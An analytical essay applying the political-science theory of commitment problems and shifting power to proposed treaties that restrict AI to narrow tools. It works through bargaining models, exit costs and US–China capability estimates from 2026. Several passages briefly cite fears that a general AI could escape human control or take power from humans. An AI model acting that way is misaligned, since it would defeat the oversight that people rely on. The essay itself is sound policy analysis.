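# Commitment problems from shifting power in treaties that restrict AI to narrow tools

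## What tool-only AI treaties permit and what a commitment problem is

A tool-only treaty is an international agreement that bans or caps general, autonomous AI and permits narrow AI systems built for specific tasks. No state has signed one. People who propose roughly this kind of agreement mostly fear that a general AI more capable than humans would escape human control. They expect narrower systems to bring many of the benefits, such as safer cars and better drugs, with much less of that danger.

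Permitted tools can still shift the balance of power between the states that sign a treaty. A system that finds software flaws, tracks submarines or speeds up chip design can have great military or economic value without being general. Suppose one state, the leading state, has better tools and expects its advantage to grow. The other, the lagging state, has to consider whether the leader will keep its promises in ten years, when the leader may be strong enough to break them with little consequence. Without good reason to expect that it will, the lagging state may prefer to leave the treaty, or even to use force, while it still can.

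In political science, a commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer a bargain to a conflict, but the bargain fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now to keep it. The idea comes from the study of war and is decades older than any proposal for an AI treaty.

### Tools, agents and where the proposals draw the line

A narrow tool does one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. A general agent handles many kinds of task and pursues a goal over many steps without a person choosing each one. A system can be general or autonomous without being both. For example, a self-driving car acts on its own but only drives, and a chatbot can discuss nearly any subject but only replies when prompted. With different software around it, the model behind that chatbot can also run as an agent. This complicates drafting a treaty,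 because whether a system counts as a tool then depends partly on how its owner uses it.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that the world should refrain from building systems that are at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. Systems that lack at least one of these properties would count as tools and stay legal. Limits on computing power would help enforce the restriction. A tool could still be far better than any human at its own task.

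The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for a halt to the most advanced AI development, published a full draft agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) targets superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It regulates how AI systems are made more than how they behave, using limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The suggested limits would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unregulated. Outside estimates put GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at about twenty times the upper limit, so the ban would cover new models trained with far less computation than today's most advanced ones.

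The United States and China would lead a coalition that checks compliance with the limits by locating existing AI chips, tracking new ones and inspecting their use. Any concentration of more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, 16 of them would reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks but would need roughly four years to reach 10^24. The threshold is therefore low enough that a small private cluster could not plausibly train a banned model, though it could still do modest work freely.

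Because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, Scher and colleagues restrict research as well as computation. Their proposal covers research that advances frontier AI or would undermine the inspections, and has inspectors check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. It explicitly exempts safe, narrow activities such as self-driving cars.

The draft therefore permits more than narrow tools. A state could keep running, on monitored chips, the general models that existed when it signed, and it could also build narrow systems. It would not have to hold back or wait for other states, so a party with more chips, better data and better engineers could pull further ahead without breaking the rules.

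The case for the draft has some tension in it. Scher and colleagues trace most of the large-scale risks of advanced AI to increasingly capable tools, including capabilities that weaken deterrence and reward striking first. They want a halt chiefly because of a further danger, that AI will stop being a passive tool and take power from humans, but they also expect a halt to reduce geopolitical instability. That seems right for instability that ever larger models would cause, but it is much less clear for instability caused by the tools that the draft's exceptions permit.

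Enforcement has a similar weakness. Inspections are meant to catch secret cheating. For open violations, the draft relies on export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort on action to disrupt the offending programme. A coalition led by the United States and China could do all of this to a third country, but it is harder to see who would do it to either of them. Open departure by one of the two (exit, as distinct from cheating or attack) is the case that matters most for a treaty between them.

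### Why states usually have something to settle for

War destroys things that both sides value. Two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end could agree on that outcome in advance and divide what the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) made it the central puzzle why governments fight anyway. He showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides would prefer to a risky and destructive fight.

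Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. If they fight, the lagging state can expect to end up with 40 and the leading state with 60, but each loses 10 in the fighting. War is then worth 30 to the lagging state and 50 to the leading state, a total of 80, so fighting destroys 20. Any peaceful division that gives the lagging state more than 30 and less than 50 leaves both better off than war would.

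The span from 30 to 50 is the bargaining range. If p is the share the lagging state could expect from conflict and c is the cost of conflict to each side, both as fractions of the stake, the range runs from p − c to p + c, here from 0.3 to 0.5. Its width is 2c, so a higher c leaves more room for a deal. The same arithmetic applies to conflict without armed force. For a state considering leaving a treaty and racing openly, p is the share it could expect to win by racing, and c is the cost of the race to each side.

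The result assumes that neither government enjoys gambling for its own sake, that both agree on p, and that they can divide the stake. A stake that can't be split need not prevent a deal, because states can compensate each other in other ways. Fearon cites Napoleon's sale of Louisiana to the United States, which Napoleon was apparently keener to negotiate after military threats in the US Senate.

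### Private information and commitment problems

Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach the deal. One is private information and a motive to misrepresent it. In the example, suppose the lagging state privately knows it could win 40, while the leading state believes the figure is 15. The lagging state will accept nothing below 30. The leader expects war to bring it 85 minus the cost of 10, or 75, so it will concede at most 25, and no offer satisfies both. The lagging state could say how strong it is, but the leader knows it would say the same if it were weak.

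Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians scorned Japan's army. Fearon's notes quote a historian who suggests that Japanese secrecy may have encouraged this scorn, and add that the British, as Japan's recent allies, had a more accurate view. Countries could misjudge each other's AI capabilities in the same way, because satellites can show the size of a data centre but not the algorithms that run inside it or how good the resulting models are. Inspections under a treaty could help by showing each side more of what the other has.

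Better information does not solve a commitment problem, which arises even when both sides know everything. Suppose both governments know the true figures, and also know that the lagging state's expected share from conflict will drop from 40 this year to 10 next year because the leader's tools are improving faster. Today the leader sincerely offers 40 a year permanently, which both would prefer to fighting now. But next year the bargaining range will run from 0 to 20. The lagging state can foresee that the leader will then have no reason to leave it more than 20, because fighting would be worth 80 to the leader and no court can enforce the old terms.

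The lagging state will not necessarily act. The leader might hand over enough this year to make up for the lagging state's loss next year, and the lagging state might lose more from conflict than it could save. The breakdown condition is an inequality between the size of the shift in power and the losses from conflict. It determines whether any division of the benefits can still hold both sides to the agreement. Outside pressure can also partly substitute for a court. A government that breaks its word may lose trade, allies and later agreements, and this threat deters it for as long as it needs what other countries can withhold.

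### Prevention and pre-emption

A lagging state that acts because it expects its position to worsen has a preventive motive, whereas a state acts pre-emptively when it believes an attack is imminent. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard example of prevention, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons to attack with. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual, though disputed, example of pre-emption.

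Pre-emption requires an advantage in moving first. Suppose the lagging state in the example would instead win 55 by striking first and only 25 if the leader did, with costs still at 10 each. Striking first would then be worth 45 to the lagging state and 65 to the leader, which would therefore concede at most 35. No bargaining range would remain, even though neither state's strength is changing over time. In general, this happens when the gain from moving first exceeds 2c. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, described how each side's fear of a surprise attack might increase the other's in such a situation. Fearon notes that Robert Powell, another theorist of bargaining, denied that rational adversaries would fall into that spiral.

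The motive for preventive war does not depend on such an advantage. The lagging state may be quite sure that nobody will attack it this decade and still dislike where the balance of power is heading. A hotline can calm a government that has mistaken an exercise or a software failure for the start of an attack, but it does little to reassure one that correctly sees it is falling behind. Discussions of AI and war often use "pre-emptive" for both motives, which makes it easy to recommend the wrong remedy.

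### From superintelligence to permitted tools

Writers who apply the commitment problem to AI have often focused on superintelligence. The first state to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. It might outgrow the rest of the world economically or invent weapons that nobody could counter. It might also find a way to destroy its rivals' second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Such a state would no longer need anything that other countries could withhold, so the ordinary penalties for breaking a treaty would not deter it. Its rivals, expecting this, would have a self-interested reason to go to war before the project succeeded.

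On this argument, the rivals could not accept the lack of a guarantee that the leading state would share the wealth from superintelligence and leave other countries alone. If it could bind itself to do so, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war. More openness about AI capabilities would probably reduce the risk by narrowing disagreement about relative strength, but it could also alarm a government that discovers how far behind it has fallen.

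If a tool-only treaty works, nobody builds superintelligence, which removes the most extreme version of this scenario. A state could still gain a lead from permitted tools, but the superintelligence argument must be adapted to fit that case. Such a lead would probably grow gradually, and it might level off long before it freed the leader from outside pressure. A lagging state has less reason to do anything drastic if its decline is modest and slow. But the leader would be gaining strength lawfully. Inspectors could certify full compliance every year while the balance of power shifted, and the lagging state would have no violation to protest and no sanction to invoke. How serious the problem is depends on how much power the tools shift, and how fast. The superintelligence argument could largely skip that question because it assumed an overwhelming lead.

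### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no binding treaty limits the AI that the United States or China may build. But Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The Washington meeting produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's State Council still called it AI in its own announcement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify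 using the channel and what notice each side would owe the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement the next day as meaning that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The leaders also still disagreed about regulation. Euronews' *US President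 Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

The incident channel and the pledge on military decisions help guard against accidents and false alarms, and so against pre-emption. They do not address the preventive motive, because they neither slow anyone's progress nor promise the weaker side anything later. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead.

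American policy on chips points the same way. In mid-November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). It took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American firms. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

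Anyone drafting a treaty today would have to decide what happens to these controls. Scher and colleagues would apply export controls mainly to states outside their proposed agreement, and suggest access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as one reward for joining. If the United States instead signed a tool-only treaty and kept its current restrictions on China, the treaty would cap general AI for both countries while US policy kept holding back China's permitted tools. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the trade truce between their countries is set to expire on 10 January 2027.

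## Testing whether an expected power shift breaks an agreement

An agreement can survive a large shift in its members' relative power if the side gaining power can compensate the side losing it. Whether it can offer enough depends on four quantities, which anyone judging a treaty can roughly estimate before arguing about particular AI systems.

### Why handing over everything this year may not be enough

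In the earlier example, the lagging state's expected share from conflict drops from 40 this year to 10 next year. Suppose the share then stays at 10, and the two states are dividing something worth 100 every year, such as the income from a shared shipping route. Conflict does lasting damage that costs each side 10 every year. Both governments value a benefit next year at 95 per cent of the same benefit today, so a permanent income of 1 a year is worth 20 now.

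Acting now would secure the lagging state 30 a year, which is worth 600. If it waits, the leader can hand over at most the full 100 this year. From next year the leader could secure 80 a year by fighting, so the lagging state would get at most 20 a year, which is worth 380 now. Waiting is therefore worth at most 480, so the lagging state does better by acting now.

Conflict now would leave both sides worse off than a permanent split of 40 to 60. The lagging state would get 600 instead of 800, and the leader 1,000 instead of 1,200. But since the lagging state can count on only 380 from later years, the leader would have to pay it 220 this year to match the 600, out of an income of 100. The leader would therefore have to spread the payments over several years, and after the first year it would be strong enough to stop paying. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, finds the same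 problem behind models of coups, long civil wars and preventive wars. In each, one side can't hand over enough at once and can't bind itself to hand over the rest later. A loan or a third party's money could ease the problem by letting the leader pay more this year.

The result doesn't require bargaining to continue forever. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), work through a version with only two equally weighted rounds. One state's chance of winning a war falls from 3/4 in the first round to 1/3 in the second. If it fights at once, it expects one and a half rounds' worth of benefit, minus its own costs. If it waits, it can get the whole benefit in the first round and at most a third of the benefit in the second, plus the costs its opponent avoids by not fighting. It prefers to fight whenever the two sides' combined costs are less than a sixth of one round's benefit.

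In each of these cases, the declining state fears what Fearon describes as the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, rather than an attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over a country that relied on imported oil. A leading state's sincere promise never to attack anyone with its AI tools therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved, because the lagging state may be worried about trade terms, disputed islands or whose technical standards the world adopts.

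Fearon also points out that the declining side has its own commitment problem. If it could bind itself now to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to fight this year. It can't bind itself this way, because next year the worse terms will still be better than a war.

### The breakdown condition

In the general case, let each year's benefits total 1. The declining side could win a share p by acting now or p′ by acting next year, and each side loses c a year from conflict. A benefit next year is worth δ times the same benefit today, so receiving 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ).

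By acting now, the declining side secures p − c a year, worth (p − c)/(1 − δ). By acting next year, the rising side could secure 1 − p′ − c a year, which is worth δ(1 − p′ − c)/(1 − δ) today. All the benefits there will ever be are worth 1/(1 − δ). If the two claims add up to more than that, no division can satisfy both. Multiplying everything by 1 − δ gives the breakdown condition:

(p − c) + δ(1 − p′ − c) > 1

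The bargain fails when what the declining side can secure now plus what the rising side can secure next year exceeds the total to be divided. In the example, the sum is 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1.06, so the bargain fails.

Powell proved that when a condition of this kind holds somewhere along every path that avoids waste, all the game's equilibria are wasteful. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing alone. Many games have both a wasteful equilibrium and a better one, which makes it hard to explain why sensible governments would end up in the wasteful one. Powell's result avoids this difficulty because no better equilibrium exists when his condition holds.

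The same inequality can be rearranged to compare the shift in power with the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Powell derives it in this form in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The surplus is 2c a year, the width of the bargaining range. For very patient governments, with δ close to 1, the bargain fails when p − p′ exceeds 2c. Less patient governments can tolerate a somewhat larger fall, because a large concession this year is worth more to them.

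A constant gap in power does not break an agreement in this model, because the sum is always below 1 when p′ equals p. A leader that could take nine-tenths of everything can have a stable treaty with a state that could take one-tenth, provided neither expects those shares to change.

The following examples use δ = 0.95 and show how much the cost of conflict matters, but they are not estimates for any real pair of states. If the sides start level, with p = 0.5, and conflict costs each of them 0.05, the sum is 0.45 + 0.95 × (0.95 − p′). This exceeds 1 when p′ is below about 0.37, so a one-year fall of about 13 points is enough to break the deal. If conflict costs each side 0.2, p′ has to fall to about 0.06 before the deal breaks. At a cost of 0.25, no fall is large enough, even one that leaves the declining side with no chance of winning anything. Nuclear weapons matter because a state that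 can still retaliate keeps c very high however far it falls behind.

The size of next year's shift is rarely certain. Powell's general version uses the rising side's expected payoff in place of a known one. Suppose p = 0.5, c = 0.05, and the declining side's share will either stay where it is or collapse to 0.1. The deal breaks if the chance of collapse is one in three, but holds if it is three in ten. Slantchev concludes, relatedly, that doubt about the size of a shift can favour peace if the declining state thinks a mild decline likely enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about preventive conflict over a decisive American lead in AI, similarly argues that reassurance has a better chance with rivals who seriously doubt that they will be trampled. It treats rivals who are very confident that they will be as the hardest case.

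### Why Fearon's inequality looks different

Fearon's original condition is δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning this year and next, and c_B is the declining side's cost of war. Part of the difference arises because Fearon uses the rising side's chances instead of the declining side's, and counts the cost of war once instead of every year. A one-time cost of c_B is equivalent to an annual cost of c_B(1 − δ).

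The rest of the difference comes from who makes the offers. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes every demand, and the declining side can only accept or fight. From next year on, the rising side will leave the declining side exactly what fighting would bring, p′ − c, and keep the whole surplus. The breakdown condition above assumes instead that the declining side might get as much as p′ + c, the most the rising side would concede rather than fight. In the same symbols, bargaining in Fearon's model fails when p − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ − c).

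That changes the answers considerably. The table shows the level the declining side's share must fall to within a year for the bargain to fail, if the share starts at 0.5 and δ = 0.95.

| Cost of conflict to each side | Declining side gets the surplus from next year | Rising side keeps the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | no fall is enough | 0.46 |

When the rising side keeps the surplus, a fall of three or four points is enough and the cost of war hardly matters. A costly war makes acting now less attractive, but it also makes acting next year less attractive, so the rising side can demand more once it is stronger. The two effects nearly cancel. The usual reassurance that war would be terrible for everyone therefore depends on the declining side getting some of what peace saves. (At extreme costs the cancelling stops. If conflict would leave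 the declining side almost nothing even today, it will wait.)

The two columns mark out a range in which an agreement's survival depends on how the parties will renegotiate. With a cost of 0.05, an agreement can survive a fall to 0.40, but not if the stronger party can dictate terms every year. A fall to 0.35 breaks it even if the stronger party is as generous as its own interests allow. The main test identifies only agreements that can't hold, so a treaty that passes it may still fail.

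### Shifts that take many years

A fall of 13 points in a year would be extraordinary in normal great-power politics. Powell recalls a suggestion from earlier research in this line that uneven economic growth shifts military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though plausible figures are hard to find for such simple models. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell concedes that the condition seems to require a very large shift. One reason for doubt is that a declining state can usually move money from consumption to arms and make up some of the loss. Powell leaves open how important the mechanism is in practice.

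Slower shifts look easier to manage. Slantchev notes that spreading a given shift over several rounds of bargaining can make each step small enough for the two sides to adjust without fighting. This is a standard conclusion, and it is why writers on commitment problems usually refer to "large and rapid" shifts.

It needs a qualification, which Colin Krainin supplied in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017). A shift that is harmless in any one year can still cause a preventive war if it goes on for long enough. To extend the test, suppose the rising side hands over everything for T years, after which the declining side's share from conflict has fallen to p_T. Even that arrangement fails if

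(p − c) + δ^T(1 − p_T − c) > 1

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.05 again, suppose the declining side loses 5 points a year. After one year its share is 0.45 and the sum is 0.925, so the agreement passes the one-year test. After ten years its share is zero and the sum is 0.45 + 0.95^10 × 0.95, or about 1.02, so the agreement fails. It fails on every horizon from six years to ten. If the side loses 3 points a year instead, the sum is about 0.91 after one year and 0.90 after ten, and it does not exceed 1 on any other horizon. With these figures, the agreement begins to fail on some horizon when the loss reaches roughly 4.7 points a year.

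The one-year test misses this because it counts only what the rising side could win by fighting next year. By then, the rising side will also know that it can do better by waiting, so it will not settle for what it could win by fighting then. The declining side can foresee this today. The test therefore has to cover as many years as the shift might last, even if the change from each renewal to the next looks tolerable.

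Patience makes the problem worse. If δ is 0.9 instead of 0.95, a fall of 5 points a year no longer breaks the deal, however long the horizon, because early concessions count for more and the bad years at the end count for less. This weakens the hope that concern for the future will hold a treaty together, because the governments that respond most to threats to withhold later cooperation also mind a slow decline most.

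### When the concession itself shifts power

So far we have assumed that the leader compensates the other side with something like money, which doesn't change either side's strength. But states often bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as high ground in a border dispute. Each concession then weakens the side that makes it and invites another demand. In a model that Powell describes, Fearon found that this process never ends in war as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. The stronger side takes a little at a time, always stopping just before its opponent would prefer to fight.

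The exception is a concession that shifts the balance abruptly, as giving up a mountain pass might. In Fearon's version, any such jump can cause a war between sufficiently patient states, because the one-time loss from fighting is tiny compared with an endless stream of benefits. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, so a much bigger jump, at least d/(1 − d), is needed to ensure a war. If war destroys a tenth of those benefits, the jump must be at least about 11 percentage points. Powell thinks it less plausible that features of terrain would cause a jump that large.

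AI treaties involve many concessions of this kind, including chip quotas, access to models and permission to deploy a new class of tool. The territorial argument suggests that a lagging state could accept many small increases in what the leader may deploy and still refuse a single step that made an important defence obsolete. It also suggests that concessions by the leader, such as handing over chips, can benefit the lagging state this year and also raise what it could win next year.

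### From war to leaving a treaty

In the handbook chapter, Powell states the condition for any costly option that ends the bargaining and fixes what each side receives, so it also applies outside war. For example, a political party that expects to lose office may tie its policies up in procedures that its successors will find hard to undo. Policy becomes more rigid than even the party would like, but the party keeps more of what it wanted. Leaving a treaty and racing openly is similar up to a point, but applying the condition to a tool-only treaty extends models that have nothing to do with AI.

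For exit, p and p′ are the shares that the lagging state could expect by leaving now or a year later, and c covers lost trade, sanctions, damaged reputation and the expense and danger of the race. A lagging state is the weaker side, so it has less to gain by war than an equal would, but c is usually smaller for exit than for war. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between NATO's members and China in which nobody has the technical means to halt anyone else's AI development. Finke argues that the great powers would be "bound by only minor material factors" and would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. Most of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveys set out how a single member may withdraw. A state that uses such a clause has not violated the treaty, so its reputation may suffer less than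 Finke's argument about violations implies.

Suppose the lagging state could expect a share of 0.4 by leaving now. If each side loses 0.05 from exit, the treaty fails when that share falls below about 0.27 within a year, a drop of 13 points. If each side loses only 0.02, the threshold is near 0.33, a drop of 7 points. Starting from 0.4 rather than 0.5 makes little difference by itself. With a loss of 0.05, the necessary drop is about 13 points either way. If the leader can dictate terms every year, the threshold is about 0.37 whether each side loses 0.05 or 0.02.

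A low exit cost also matters over longer periods. Suppose the lagging state's share falls from 0.4 by 5 percentage points a year, reaching zero after eight years. With an exit cost of 0.05, the sum reaches 0.98 and the treaty narrowly survives. With an exit cost of 0.02, it reaches 1.03 and the treaty fails. Two governments with identical expectations about AI could reach opposite decisions because one expects little reaction from its trading partners.

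At a cost of 0.05, a very weak member that could expect less than about 0.15 by leaving can't fail the one-year test, because it has too little left to lose. The danger comes from a state that trails but could still do quite well on its own, which describes China far better than it does most of the countries that might sign.

The two sides' costs need not be equal, because the breakdown condition adds the lagging state's cost of leaving now to δ times the leader's cost of leaving next year. A penalty on the leader for abandoning the terms later is thus nearly as useful as an equal penalty on the lagging state for leaving today. This gives negotiators a reason to consider penalties on the leader as well as on the state that seems tempted to leave, which they are likely to think of first. Penalizing the leader works only if the lagging state receives some of the surplus, because otherwise the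 lagging state has no reason to care what a breakdown would cost the leader.

### What happens after exit

The comparison with war is weakest in how the contest ends. In the simplest models, a war eliminates the loser and fixes the winner's share for good. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a rough model of AI agreements in which a state that defects restarts the race, with some advantage for having moved first. One side may eventually win a secure, dominant position, but the defection itself doesn't determine which side.

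The same test can include the advantage of moving first. Powell shows that a surprise attack fits the general condition because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and so loses power by waiting. A state that stays in a treaty while its rival prepares to leave is in a similar position. If the rival's head start is worth several points, p′ is several points lower than it would be based on the trend in AI tools alone.

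A head start may not last, so p must be the average share over all the years after exit, with later years counting for less. Suppose leaving would give the lagging state a share of 0.4 for three years, after which the leader recovers and holds that share to 0.25. The weighted average is about 0.27. With an exit cost of 0.02, the treaty then fails only if another year's delay would cut that average below about 0.19. Using the early figure of 0.4 for p would wrongly put that threshold at 0.33.

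Whether a lagging state gains anything lasting by leaving the treaty depends on how its exit affects the leader. Slantchev notes that fighting helps the declining side partly because it slows its opponent's rise, in a version of the war model where a battle can end in stalemate and talks resume. War can destroy factories and data centres, but exit destroys nothing and frees both states from the cap on general AI at the same time. A state that is behind in both narrow tools and general AI might therefore fall behind faster after leaving.

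*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) was prompted by a proposed pause in frontier AI by the United States and China, but it models a generic leader and follower. It is mainly about secret advances, not narrow tools or open departure. In its illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Under the paper's assumptions about what each government stands to gain, a leader that learns of an advance in time will restart its own development. A state that leaves openly alerts its rival at once, so exit is most attractive to a lagging state that expects the leader to hesitate, or that thinks it could do better in general AI than it is doing in tools. Such a state might also leave as a bargaining tactic, hoping to return on better terms. A state gains less and loses less from an exit it can reverse, so both p and c should be lower in that case.

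The danger of the race may be the largest part of c. In Gan's main calibration, unrestrained development has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, with 25 per cent as a lower case. Gan presents both figures as features of a scenario, not as estimates. Suppose both governments believed that a renewed race had a 25 per cent chance of destroying everything they were competing for. Each would then value its share of the winnings at three-quarters of the face amount. Starting from 0.4, and with no other costs, the lagging state would have to expect its share to fall to about 0.02 in a year before leaving made sense. If both governments put the chance at 5 per cent, a much smaller fall, to 0.31, would be enough.

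These quantities are all beliefs, and the models assume that both sides share them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that states might fight a preventive war, even at the risk of nuclear war, to deny a rival a decisive strategic advantage from superintelligence. This would be especially so if the rival's AI were evidently in an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of self-improvement. But the paper also gives reasons for doubt, including that policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It argues that the same complacency may lead them to underestimate the danger of AI that escapes control. A government that doubts superintelligence has less reason to break an agreement over it, because it expects no great shift in power, but also less reason to keep one, because it sees no great danger in racing.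 Under a tool-only treaty, these two effects may not offset each other. A defence ministry can watch a narrow system find software flaws or track submarines, and worry about where that leads without believing in superintelligence. Its government could then expect a real decline in power if it stayed in the treaty and still think it could leave at little risk.

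## Estimating how far permitted AI tools shift power

Researchers usually measure a lead in AI in months, but the breakdown condition depends on p′, the declining side's share next year. Converting a lead in months into p′ takes several steps, and most of the uncertainty comes from steps that no AI benchmark measures.

### From a lead in tools to p′

Suppose two states claim the same island, and the lagging state would have an even chance of winning a fight over it today. A new targeting tool would cut that chance to 20 per cent if the leader fielded it everywhere and the lagging state did not respond, a full effect of 30 percentage points. If the leader can complete only half of that rollout within a year, the effect is about 15 points, and if the lagging state can copy or counter half of that, 7.5 points remain. If the island makes up a fifth of everything the two states bargain over, the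 tool lowers the lagging state's overall share by 1.5 points, say from 50 to 48.5 per cent.

Each tool therefore lowers the share by w × e × f × (1 − k), where w is the weight of the contest, e is the tool's full effect, f is the fraction fielded by next year, and k is the fraction of the effect that the rival offsets. This formula is only a way to add up estimates and doesn't come from the bargaining models, which take p′ as given. It also ignores the ways tools combine, such as when a cyber attack blinds an air-defence network and makes missiles more useful. But it does show that the estimate depends on whether a narrow system can do the job, how long fielding takes, and how soon the rival can copy or counter it.

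A steady lead does not necessarily shift power. If the leader always gets each new tool eight months early, the lagging state's share of power is low but constant. Power keeps shifting only if the lead grows, if the leader uses it to build something lasting, such as a larger arms industry, or if progress speeds up so that each month of lag is a greater disadvantage.

AI progress in cyber operations has sped up. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimated doubling time for this length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and two later models exceeded both trends. With a doubling time of 8 months, a rival seven months behind the leader can complete tasks a little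 over half as long as the leader can. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the same rival can complete tasks about a third as long.

### The measured gap between American and Chinese AI

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Finke assumes the same seven-month gap in discussing a possible treaty. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind.

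CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and then compares how the best American and Chinese models have improved over time. The overall figure doesn't show how widely the gap varies between fields. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 per cent of the problems on one mathematics test, against 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 32 per cent of a set of hard hacking challenges, against 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked only about two months behind.

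Other reports describe almost no gap. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as finding that it had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent in October. A gap of a few per cent can be consistent with a lag of many months, because leading models all score near the top of an easy test. On one science benchmark, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 96. Across all its tests, however, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high as DeepSeek's. Results on hard tasks with military uses are a better guide to power than an average score.

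All these figures describe general models, whose further development a tool-only treaty would restrict. They are a reasonable proxy for skill at building AI, and perhaps for cyber tools, because states already use general models for cyber operations. They are a much weaker guide to a submarine detector, which depends on sonar recordings and underwater sensors that no public benchmark covers, or to drone production, where a country can be ahead even if its chatbots are eight months behind.

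### Which side is declining

Reports conflict on whether the American lead over China in AI is shrinking or growing. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the best public American models in one set of coding tests. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) still described the gap as closing. By late November, after the United States had acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and training on American models' outputs, reports suggested that the lead was growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said Chinese models might lag by up to nine months, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, said the lead had grown from three to six months to nine months.

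Estimates of computing power favour the United States much more clearly. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI.

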